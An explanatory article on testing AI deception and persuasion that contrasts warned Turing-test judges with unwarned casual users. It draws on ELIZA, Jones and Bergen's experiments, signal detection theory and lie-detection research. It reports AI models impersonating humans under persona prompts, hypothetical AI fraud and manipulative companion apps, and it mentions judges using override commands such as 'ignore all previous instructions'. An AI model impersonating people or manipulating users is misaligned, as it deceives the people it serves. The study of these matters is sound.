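# Casual users and adversarial judges in tests of AI deception and persuasion

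## What the two kinds of judge are

Researchers test whether an AI system can deceive or persuade people in two very different situations. Some recruit volunteers, tell them that a machine is taking part in a conversation, and ask them to identify it. Others observe people who encounter an AI, or text and pictures it produced, while they are busy with something else.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited some judges online for pay and others among students for course credit. Each judge used a split screen to chat with another participant on one side and an AI system on the other. The judge started both conversations and wrote messages of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge had to pick the human, say how confident they were and give a reason. By contrast, someone at home might get a message from an unknown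 number, in which a cheerful stranger thinks they met at a barbecue and asks how the new job is going. Nobody has mentioned AI to the recipient or asked them for a verdict, and they may answer out of politeness or not at all.

The person at the split screen is an adversarial judge, someone who knows that deception is possible and has the task of exposing it. An adversarial judge may use probes, which are questions or actions meant to reveal whether the other party is an AI or is being deceptive. The person with the phone is a casual user, someone who meets an AI or its output while doing something else and has not been told to look for deception. Casual users may know that they are dealing with an AI, as people do when they ask a chatbot for a recipe. The people who make safety tests, company policies and laws also have in mind a kind of person who might be deceived or persuaded, and that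 kind of person is the assumed judge.

This distinction raises the questions of how much results differ between casual users and adversarial judges, which group is easier to deceive or persuade, and which group a safety test should assume. The direction of the difference is not obvious. Casual users have no reason for suspicion, which should make impersonation easier, but they can also put down their phones without reading a message, in which case it can't persuade them.

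### Deception, impersonation, persuasion and manipulation

To deceive someone is to make them believe something false. For example, a booking assistant deceives a customer if it tells them that one room is left when twenty are empty. This definition concerns the effect on the customer and leaves open whether the AI has intentions. Impersonation is deception about who or what is speaking, as when an AI passes for a human or a cloned voice passes for a daughter in trouble. Jones and Bergen treat the Turing test as a direct measure of a model's ability to make people falsely believe it is a real person. To bring out that ability, they gave some models a persona prompt, meaning instructions to behave as a particular kind of person, in this case a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

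Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through messages, which need not be false. A chatbot that changes a parent's mind about a vaccine by answering their worries with accurate figures has persuaded without deceiving. Manipulation uses pressure, flattery or some weakness in a person to bypass their judgment, whereas honest persuasion appeals to that judgment. For example, a companion app might act hurt whenever the user says goodbye, to keep them online. Philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a message can easily be both deceptive and manipulative.

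Researchers measure deception and persuasion differently. Whether a chat partner is an AI has a right answer, so researchers can report a detection rate, the share of AI or fake cases that people correctly identify, and a false alarm rate, the share of genuine cases that they wrongly call AI or fake. Together, the two rates let researchers separate sensitivity, how well a person tells fake from genuine, from criterion, how much evidence the person needs before calling something fake. Persuasion has no such right answer, so researchers compare the opinions or actions of people who received a message with those of people who did not. In these tests, an adversarial judge is a person who knows that the message may be an AI's attempt to change their mind and whose job is to see through it.

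### Six differences

The labels "casual" and "adversarial" each combine six factors that can vary separately: whether the judge is warned, has a motive to catch the AI, is free to probe it, is skilled, has a human to compare it with, and is free to leave.

A warned person has heard that AI or fake material may be present, and an unwarned person has not. Humphrys (2008), in *How my program passed the Turing Test*, describes an early case with both. As a student in Dublin, he wrote a rude, aggressive imitation of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, and in February 1989 he set it to answer messages on BITNET, a network that linked universities around the world. Most of his friends knew it was a program, which he found limited their conversations. A stranger at Drake University in Iowa did not know, and argued with it for an hour and a half. Humphrys calls the element of surprise crucial, but one such case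 cannot isolate its effect. His friends also knew how he talked, so he needed strangers as well as surprise, and by his own description he was waiting for someone with the right temperament.

Motive is separate from warning, because a warned person may still not care. Jones and Bergen instructed their judges, and their paper suggests that future studies could add rewards for participants. Outside an experiment, a person's motive can work against detecting a machine. In *A Turing Test Passed*, Bobrow describes a vice president at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a computing firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who came in one Saturday morning hoping to use the computer for a demonstration. A note on the teletype told users to end their messages with a period. He thought the machine was connected to Bobrow's home, but it was running a version of ELIZA. He wanted access to the computer, and the program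 kept turning his remarks into questions. When he left out a period and got no answer, he telephoned Bobrow, woke him up and demanded to know why he was being so "snotty". It took a while to convince him that he had been typing to a computer.

The vice president was as free to probe as any judge in a laboratory. He could have asked Bobrow something only Bobrow would know, but he had no reason to. People who read an article or hear a recording can't probe at all, because the material is fixed. The vice president also had relevant skill. He worked at a computing firm and knew the man he thought he was talking to, and this knowledge might well have exposed the program if he had thought to use it. Skill can also mean familiarity with the typical mistakes of AI systems, or knowledge of the subject under discussion.

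In a two-party test, a judge talks to a single partner and says whether it is human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one AI at once and must pick the human. Jones and Bergen expect the three-party version to be harder for the machine. The judge can compare the AI with a real person instead of a remembered idea of how people write. The judge also knows the base rate, or how common AI is among everyone they talk to, because exactly one of the two partners is a machine. In a two-party test, a judge can go wrong by calling everyone human or everyone a machine. The usual score in a three-party test is the win rate, the share of tests in which the judge mistakes the AI for the human. Random guessing produces a win rate of 50%. Someone answering a message at home has no second conversation for comparison and no idea of the base rate.

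Judges also differ in whether they are free to leave. Several people who came across Humphrys's program without warning left after a line or two. Nobody knows what they believed about it, so they count neither as deceived nor as having caught it. Many experiments remove this freedom by paying participants to read a message or hold a conversation to its end, which is called captive exposure. Outside the laboratory, much depends on reach, the share of targeted people who read the message or enter the conversation. In *How to make a computer appear intelligent*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1962), who wrote ELIZA, proposed measuring the success of a seemingly intelligent program by the percentage of exposed observers it fools, multiplied by the time they take to catch on. By that measure, a program that fools 20 out of 100 people for ten minutes (0.2 × 10 = 2) does better than one that fools 60 for two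 minutes (0.6 × 2 = 1.2).

The table compares the typical forms of four common study designs on these six differences. In a survey experiment, researchers show participants texts, pictures or clips inside a questionnaire. In a covert field study, they put AI accounts or messages among people going about their business, without announcing it. In a usage-log analysis, they read records of conversations people had with an AI assistant for their own purposes.

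| Study design | Warned | Motive to catch the AI | Free to probe | Skill | Human to compare with | Free to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party test | Yes | Yes, by instruction | Yes, within a time limit | Usually lay people | Yes, side by side | Hardly: payment or credit depends on taking part |
| Survey experiment | Depends on the study | Only if the task is detection | No, if the material is fixed | Usually lay people | Sometimes | Hardly, for the same reason |
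| Covert field study | No | No | Yes in a chat, no with a fixed post | Whoever happens to be there | Other people around, but unlabeled | Yes |
| Usage-log analysis | Of the AI, yes; of deception, usually not | Rarely | Yes | Whoever uses the assistant | No | Yes |

Most of these designs mix casual and adversarial conditions. Participants in a survey experiment may have had no more warning than the person with the phone, but they have to read to the end and cannot ask questions. A three-party test and a covert field study differ in warning, motive, comparison and freedom to leave, so researchers can learn little about the effect of warning alone by comparing their results. To isolate that effect, they have to vary the warning and hold the rest fixed.

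### Turing's average interrogator

The judge in the original Turing test is a mixture of the casual and the adversarial. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The interrogator is adversarial in that he knows one party is trying to deceive him. He may also ask questions as penetrating as he likes, as Jack Copeland explains in his introduction to the paper, and the human witness must help him get the answer right. But Turing's forecast was about an "average interrogator", who in about fifty years would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

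Two years later, Turing returned to the test in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). He replaced the lone interrogator with a jury, whose members would judge many times and sometimes face a real man. The machine would pass if it fooled a considerable proportion of them. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, recounts that when the others asked what the judges might ask, Turing answered "Anything". However, he wanted the judges to "not be expert about machines".

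Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, offers two reasons for this choice. The first is that Turing thought experts err toward denying a machine intelligence, and everyone else toward granting it. He wrote in a 1948 report that people feel little temptation to see intelligence in a thing whose behavior they can explain and predict, so one observer may consider it intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, will not. The second reason concerns the test's purpose. Turing expected "general educated opinion" about thinking machines to change by the end of the century, and ordinary judges would reflect such a change, while specialists might be too close to the subject to notice it. The 1948 passage supports the first reason well. The second is more of an inference from how Turing placed the two forecasts side by side.

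A writer in The New Atlantis objects that Turing never justified drawing conclusions about thought from an unspecified number of observers with unspecified qualifications. The objection has some force against the test as a proof of thinking, but less against Turing's forecast, which names a kind of judge, a time and a rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats such figures as settings that anyone running the test can adjust. Turing seems to have thought that the settings mattered a great deal. He had given machines fifty years to mislead an average interrogator three times in ten, but in the 1952 broadcast he said it would be at least 100 years before one stood any chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts differ in the standard of success as well as in the questioning, so the extra decades can't be attributed to the judge alone.

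Bobrow presents the vice president's mistake that Saturday morning as one of the first passes of the Turing test. It does not count as a pass on the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, which requires the program to survive questioning, over many trials, by someone who knows that a machine is present. That reading fits Turing's text better. The mistake still matters to anyone worried about fraud, because fraudsters do not warn their targets.

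### The ELIZA effect

ELIZA is the reason researchers distrust the impressions of ordinary users. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) explains that the program scans a typed sentence for keywords and generally acts on the highest-ranked one. It matches the sentence against a template attached to that keyword, cuts the sentence into pieces, and fits some of them into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it finds the words "you" and "me", takes what is between them, and produces "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it uses a remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

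ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the question has a purpose. In the same way, the program's users supply the background knowledge and insight themselves, then credit the program with them. This is called the ELIZA effect, in which people judge a program by its output and attribute far more understanding, feeling or intelligence to it than it has. Turing had noticed something similar in 1948, when he wrote that playing chess against a machine gave the feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

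The effect takes two forms, and a warning works differently on each. In one, a person mistakes the program for a human, as the vice president did. Weizenbaum reports that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In the other, a person knows that it is a program but responds to it as if it understood. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users kept confiding in ELIZA after Weizenbaum had explained to them how it worked, and that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. If the story is accurate, warning her that she was talking to a machine would have made no difference, because she already knew. The story is also hard to reconcile with Weizenbaum's remark in the 1966 paper that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone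 explains its inner workings.

These are anecdotes, with no comparison group and no count of how many people responded this way. Weizenbaum recognized this and proposed experiments in which subjects would believe that a person in another room was typing the replies. The researcher would gradually make ELIZA worse to find the point at which subjects stopped believing this. He also asked how the initial instructions affect subjects' responses, and what people who know from the start that they are talking to a machine come to believe about it.

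## How suspicion, probing and skill add up to a detection rate

The initial instructions that interested Weizenbaum matter because they can create suspicion, and without suspicion people rarely go on to expose an AI that is posing as a human. A person usually has to suspect something, then act on the suspicion, and then reach the right verdict:

chance of catching the AI = P(suspects) × P(probes, given suspicion) × P(judges correctly, given a probe)

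Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges in a Turing test are right about the AI 80% of the time. The researcher has told them that a machine is present and asked them to find it, so suspicion and probing are both close to certain, and their chance of catching the AI is about 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 80%. Now suppose that casual users are just as skilled but suspect an AI in only 2% of cases and follow up half of those suspicions. Their chance is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8%, a hundredth of the judges' chance.

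The factors multiply, so the detection rate can't exceed the smallest one. If training made everyone's verdicts perfect, the detection rate would rise from 80% to 100% for the judges and from 0.8% to 1% for the users. If the users instead became suspicious in 20% of cases, they would catch 8% of the AIs without any gain in skill.

The formula simplifies in several ways. An AI can give itself away without a probe, for instance by mentioning that it is a language model. People with good grounds for suspicion may also probe better than people with a vague feeling. For someone looking at a photograph or reading an article, "probing" means checking, such as searching for the picture's origin. The 0.8% figure is the chance that one person detects the AI on one occasion. If an AI contacts 10,000 such users, about 80 of them will catch it, which may be enough to expose a whole campaign if they tell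 others.

### Separating skill from readiness to accuse

The share of AIs a judge catches doesn't by itself measure the last factor, judging correctly. Someone who calls every chat partner a machine will catch every AI without any skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, addresses this by separating sensitivity, the ability to tell AIs from humans, from criterion, how much evidence a judge needs before calling a partner an AI.

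A reader is sorting messages into AI-written and human-written. A hit is an AI message that the reader correctly identifies, so the hit rate is the detection rate. The theory assumes that each message leaves the reader with an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary, because some people write stiffly and some AI messages are charming. On a scale from "surely human" to "surely machine", the impressions from human messages form one bell curve and those from AI messages form another, closer to the machine end. The curves usually overlap, and in the simplest version of the theory they have the same width.

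Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale beyond which the reader says "AI". Researchers can't see either of them directly, but they can work them out from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reader with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. The usual measure of the criterion is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, which is 0 for this reader. A positive c means the reader needs more evidence before accusing anyone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives such formulas for the common types of task.

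A warning can change the criterion without changing sensitivity. Suppose that before any warning the reader caught 50% of AI messages and wrongly accused 4.6% of human ones. That gives a d′ of 0 − (−1.68) = 1.68 and a c of 0.84. After a warning the reader reaches 80% hits and 20% false alarms, so d′ is still 1.68 but c falls to 0. The reader now needs less evidence to make an accusation and wrongly accuses more than four times as many human writers, but is no better at telling AI from human writing. If a study reported only hits, the warning would look like a success.

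In a three-party test, judges need no criterion, because they compare two partners and pick the one who seems more human. The difference between the two impressions is d′ on average. Its standard deviation is √2, because both impressions vary and their variances add up (1 + 1 = 2). The judge is right whenever the AI seems more machine-like than the human, so

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 1.68, accuracy is Φ(1.19), or 88%, and the AI's win rate is 12%. The same person judging one partner at a time, with equal numbers of humans and AIs, would get at most 80% right. This supports Jones and Bergen's expectation that the three-party format is harder for the machine. It also means that a gap of eight points between two studies can come entirely from their formats.

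### Why most accusations are wrong when fakes are rare

Experiments often use equal numbers of fake and genuine items, a balance that is rare elsewhere. Suppose 1% of the messages a person receives are fake, and the person has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Out of 10,000 messages, the person catches 80 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags 1,980 of the 9,900 genuine ones. About 4% of the flagged messages (80 of 2,060) are fake. The table applies the same calculation to the reader from the warning example.

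| Invented example | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 50% | 80% |
| Genuine messages accused | 4.6% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Correct verdicts if half of the messages are fake | 73% | 80% |
| Correct verdicts if 1% are fake | 95% | 80% |
| Correct accusations if 1% are fake | 10% | 4% |

The warning raises overall accuracy in a laboratory where half the messages are fake, but lowers it from 95% to 80% in an inbox where fakes are rare.

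Low suspicion can be sensible. Suppose that checking a message takes a minute, that being fooled leads to an hour of trouble, and that checking a fake message prevents this 80% of the time. Checking a fake then saves 48 minutes on average, so checking every message saves time overall only if more than one in 48 is fake, and that ignores the annoyance to honest people who come under suspicion. If being fooled means losing savings that took a thousand hours to earn, the break-even point drops to one in 48,000. Someone who doesn't question whether a stranger is genuine during a chat about football, but does when the stranger mentions an investment, is responding to the stakes.

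People seem to have learned that falsehood is rare. Brashier and Marsh, in *Judging Truth*, say people tend to accept new claims partly because most claims they meet are true. But this reasoning treats the share of fakes as fixed. Deceivers can choose where to operate, and Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, point out that they should go where people are most trusting. A low rate of deception can therefore make people careless, which attracts deceivers and raises the rate.

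### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis statistically combines earlier studies from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, about 41 people judged 16 speakers, who each made one statement lasting a little under a minute. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training or lie-detection equipment.

On average, the participants were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.24. By the forced-choice formula, someone with that sensitivity would pick out the lie about 57% of the time when given one lie and one truth.

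Accuracy differed little from study to study. Some experiments found accuracy of around 70%, but these tended to be small, and Bond and DePaulo attribute such high figures to chance. In experiments where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to misjudge more of the truths, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the experiments differed mainly in how readily judges called something a lie (the criterion), and much less in how well judges could tell lies from truths.

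In studies that compared the two directly, people who talked with the speaker were no better than onlookers at separating lies from truths, but they were more inclined to believe the speaker. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to imply that someone they are talking to is a liar. This reluctance could also affect people who wonder whether a friendly chat partner is a machine, since asking would insult a human partner. However, few of these participants had a good reason to press the speaker, since only about 12% of the groups of judges had any special incentive to catch lies.

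Hartwig and Bond, in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), compared two explanations for why people are so bad at detecting lies, that they look for the wrong signs and that liars give off few useful ones. The psychologist Chris Street reads their results as favoring the second. People say they look for signs such as averted eyes, but in practice they rely on the more informative signs, which are still weak. If that is right, training judges to look harder at a speaker's behavior cannot help much.

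These figures describe human liars, so we can't assume that people detect AI at the same 54% rate. A liar usually hides a particular fact, while an AI posing as a person has to keep up the pretense in every message and may make mistakes that no human would. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker also doubts that the experiments resemble ordinary life, a worry Graham calls reasonable in *Deception detection research*. Bond and DePaulo name several differences themselves. Participants had to decide on the spot, whereas people who describe discovering a lie in real life usually say that it took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or another person. The experiments also had an unusually high share of lies. In 343 of the 384 groups, exactly half of the statements were lies, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes the same data with attention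 to that even split.

Another difference, which matters more for casual users, is that every participant in these experiments had to answer the question "Is this person lying?". Outside the laboratory, as Bond and DePaulo note, people may accept much of what they hear without asking that question. The experiments therefore set suspicion at 100% and measured the later steps in the chain.

### Truth-default theory

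The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they do not even consider that they might be hearing a lie. He considers this default useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. *When to believe lies*, his essay for a general audience published by IAI, describes checking every piece of incoming information as "an unthinkable burden".

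The theory distinguishes the truth-default state from truth bias, although the two look alike in the data. In the truth-default state, people are not suspicious and have not considered whether a message is true. Truth bias affects the criterion people use once they are suspicious, so they consider the question and still lean toward "true". A warning can end the default and leave much of the bias in place. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, which he and Steven McCornack published in 1990, warned participants were less inclined to believe what they heard, but they still leaned toward believing it.

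*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) reports that in later studies, suspicion made people better at recognizing lies and worse at recognizing truths. The gains and losses roughly cancel out, as expected if suspicion mostly moves the criterion for calling a statement a lie. The essay also argues that experiments create suspicion simply by asking about honesty. Levine's favorite illustration is the research confederate, an assistant who pretends to be another participant. Real participants almost never suspect confederates, so he describes accuracy in such cases as "near zero, not 54%".

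That comparison closely resembles the one between a casual user and an adversarial judge, and it suggests that studies of alert judges could greatly overstate how often people catch deception. But it rests on researchers' general experience with confederates. It also compares success at catching impostors with average accuracy across lies and truths. People in the experiments caught 47% of the lies, and the contrast remains large if that figure is used instead.

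Levine thinks that suspicious people can detect lies, though a speaker's manner is a poor guide compared with what the speaker says. People do much better when they can check facts, consider motives, use what they already know and encourage the other person to be honest. These are probes in the broad sense, and most lie-detection experiments rule them out. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) extends the theory to AI and begins with students who used references that an AI had made up. Looking up a reference would expose the problem, but a student who never wonders whether it exists has no reason to look.

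### Objections to the theory

In *ALIED* (Adaptive Lie Detector), Street (2015) disputes that people believe statements by default. On this account, people judge a statement by the evidence about it when that evidence is good, and otherwise make an informed guess from what they know of the situation. The guess is usually "true" because most people tell the truth most of the time. In a setting where people expect lies, the guess should be "lie", and Street cites research in which police officers, who expect suspects to lie to them, leaned toward judging statements as lies.

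Street and colleagues tested the idea directly in an experiment. Participants learned how informative four behavioral cues were, with each cue present in between 20% and 80% of truthful statements. The researchers then told them either that most speakers would lie or that most would tell the truth. When the cues were uninformative, participants leaned toward what they had been told about the speakers. When the cues were more informative, that information had little or no effect.

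Street also objects that truth-default theory is hard to test. Its list of triggers is open-ended, so a supporter can call anything that makes someone suspect a lie a trigger after the fact. This is a fair objection to using the theory to predict who will become suspicious. It is a weaker objection to the theory's claim about people who haven't been prompted to suspect a lie, because researchers can expose people to a deception without mentioning honesty and see whether anyone brings it up.

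Other evidence can be read either way. Pantazi and colleagues point to studies in which people tended to believe information even after hearing that it was inaccurate, which is hard to explain as a sensible guess. People also believe more when their minds are busy, which looks like a sign of automatic belief, but Street and Kingstone (2016) argue that informed guessing explains this result equally well. Levine reports that he has never seen a general lean toward "lie" in his own data, even under high suspicion. Street concedes that suspicion sometimes only weakens the truth bias and that his account does not explain how people combine different kinds of background knowledge. The two later compared their theories together in *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024).

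Both theories predict that casual users today will rarely suspect an AI if they regard chat partners as human, whether by default or as a reasonable guess. The predictions may diverge as AI becomes more common. If Street is right, people who learn that many accounts are automated should start to guess "AI" more often, even when nothing about a particular account seems odd. If Levine is right, that knowledge may have little effect until something reminds them of it. Measurements of how often unwarned people become suspicious, which a later section covers, are more relevant to the 2% in the invented example than either theory is.

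### When even alert judges cannot tell

Suppose an AI writes so much like a person that alert judges can't tell the difference. The two bell curves then coincide and d′ is 0. Judges in a three-party test are right half the time, since Φ(0) = 50%. In a test with one partner at a time, a judge who says "AI" in half the cases will catch 50% of the AIs and accuse 50% of the humans. The judge can move the criterion to catch 90% of the AIs, but will then accuse 90% of the humans too.

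At that point, neither care nor skill in reading the conversation improves a judge's sensitivity. Practice at spotting machine-like phrases doesn't help, because humans use them just as often. Casual users who suspect an AI in 2% of conversations, follow up on half of those suspicions and then say "AI" half the time will accuse 0.5% of the AIs and 0.5% of the humans. Alert judges still make a hundred times as many accusations, but they are no better at telling AIs from humans.

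The remaining difference is who becomes suspicious, and about what. A request for money or a warning from a bank can make users suspicious even if the wording of the conversation doesn't. Suppose users become suspicious in 10% of conversations with AI fraudsters, because those conversations tend to end in a request for money, and in 2% of conversations with honest people. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are fraudulent, users will suspect 10 fraudsters and 198 honest people. About 5% of their suspicions are justified, five times the base rate of 1%, even though nobody can tell the AI's sentences from a human's.

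Those users can still catch the fraudsters if they look for evidence elsewhere. The vice president who mistook a version of ELIZA for Bobrow eventually telephoned Bobrow at home, a check that no improvement in the program's writing could have defeated. But he called because he was angry, and until then he had not suspected a machine.

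## Turing tests with judges who know an AI is present

In some recent Turing tests, judges who knew an AI was present have failed to tell it from a person. Jones and Bergen told every judge that one of two chat partners was a machine. The judges still picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it had a persona prompt, and in 36% when it had none. In other tests, judges with the same task identified older models at least nine times out of ten. How well warned judges do therefore depends heavily on the model, its instructions, the length of the conversation and the format of the test.

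### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The first two experiments had 284 participants: 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played up to eight rounds, half as the judge and half as the human the judge had to identify. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games, each limited to five minutes. A typical conversation contained eight messages, so a judge usually wrote about four to each partner before deciding.

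The judges faced four AI systems. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B played some games with the persona prompt and some without it. The older OpenAI model GPT-4o and ELIZA, neither of which had a persona, served as weaker opponents for comparison. Even without the persona prompt, a model had considerable help, because its instructions told it to convince the judge that it was human, explained the rules and summarized recent news. Typing too fast could not reveal a machine either, because the software delayed each AI reply by about 0.3 seconds per character, as Jones and Bergen explain in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an earlier version of the paper.

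The last column of the table converts each overall win rate into sensitivity (d′) with the forced-choice formula.

| AI system | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, all | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.5 |
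| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 1.1 |

Jones and Bergen say a system passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. By that standard, both models passed in both groups when they had the persona prompt. GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, and LLaMa-3.1's was among the Prolific workers. Without the persona prompt, both models clearly failed with the students. Among the Prolific workers, their win rates of 42% and 47% were too close to 50% to count as failures, but each figure comes from fewer than 80 games.

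The students did better than the Prolific workers against every system, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because students could test each other on shared knowledge, such as campus slang and places to eat lunch. They did not test this explanation, and two of their findings fit it poorly. The students had an advantage with all but one of the questioning strategies, including those unrelated to campus life. They also picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69% of games, although the model had little information about the campus beyond the city and a list of psychology courses.

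In a third experiment, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, three times as long as before, with no option to finish early. The typical conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona prompt to GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 had a win rate of 59% (d′ = −0.3), LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt had 56% (−0.2), and ELIZA had 17% (1.4). Both modern models passed again, though GPT-5 was only marginally above 50%.

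### What a negative d′ means

GPT-4.5's d′ of −0.9 means that its messages seemed more human than the real human's, by 0.9 standard deviations on average. Judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of these games, so they were responding to a real difference between the two partners but misinterpreting it. They learned the outcomes only at the end of the session, so they had no chance to correct themselves.

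Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found a clear case of this kind of error with an AI judge. They paired people's written answers to questions about short stories with answers from a GPT model, then asked GPT-4 to pick the human answer in each pair. Its d′ was −1.11. GPT-4 took longer answers to be human, but the longer answers usually came from the GPT model.

People can also miss differences that are present in the text. In the same research, a simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, while human judges did only modestly better than chance. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games to GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. GPTZero picked the right conversation in 89% of the pairs, although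 the judges in those games had in some cases done worse than chance.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a win rate above 50% is a sign of a faulty experiment, because no machine should be able to outperform humans at being human. But a high win rate depends partly on how convincing the human competitor is. Judges can only compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and a real person may fit that idea badly. Jones and Bergen point out that if two people competed for the judge's vote, one of them would often be more convincing. They also wonder whether the human players would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

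### How the judges questioned their partners

Jones and Bergen sorted the games by the strategies judges used, and many games fell into more than one category. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about their partners' day or job. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. They asked outright whether a partner was human in 19%, tested awareness of things like the weather or the game's interface in 13%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Although the judges' task was to expose a machine, most of their conversations would have looked ordinary to an onlooker.

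Some of the most accurate judges typed nonsense or made bizarre remarks to see how the partner would react. Others tried override commands, such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions, which can make a language model drop its assigned role. Both strategies were rare. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen note that a model's training data contains a lot of writing about what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind, so human answers to such questions may be easy to imitate.

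Jones and Bergen caution that the judges chose their own strategies, so the success of those who typed nonsense or override commands doesn't show that these strategies work. A person who thinks of an override command may know more about language models or may be trying harder, and could have done well with other questions too. To find out whether the commands work, researchers would have to assign them to judges at random.

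Judges most often cited a partner's writing style, such as a typo or casual wording (27% of reasons), or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some reported only a gut feeling. Judges were most accurate when they noticed how a partner handled questions or that a partner lacked knowledge. "They didn't know something that any AI should know," one judge wrote. Turing expected a similar problem in 1950, when he wrote that a machine would have to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. Knowing too much about other subjects can also give away a modern model.

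Jones and Bergen found that more confident judges were more often right in games against ELIZA and GPT-4o. This relationship weakened or disappeared for the other models. It reversed for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, the most convincing model, where more confident judges were more often wrong.

### Tests that older models failed

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. They brought people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand into a laboratory and let each judge question a human and GPT-4-Turbo for as long as the judge wanted. They excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, in keeping with Turing's remark that judges should not be experts about machines. Each participant played only once. Judges identified the machine in 36 of the 37 games that remained after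 exclusions (97%), a d′ of about 2.7.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games of Turing's original version, with a man and a woman. On their reading of Turing, a machine passes if judges do no better at identifying it than at telling the man from the woman. Judges in the man-woman games did about as well as guessing, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by this standard as well as by the usual 50% threshold.

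Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025) had a similar outcome on a smaller scale. According to Rahimov and colleagues, judges chatted on WhatsApp for about seven minutes per session and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. With only ten games, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Temtsin and colleagues say the paper is unclear about whether judges talked to both partners at the same time.

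The largest test, described in *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), was a much looser online game that more than 1.5 million people played in a month. Players chatted with one anonymous partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against bots, so they must have done better with human partners. If between a fifth and a half of the partners were bots, players recognized between 70% and 76% of the humans, with a d′ between about 0.8 and 1.0.

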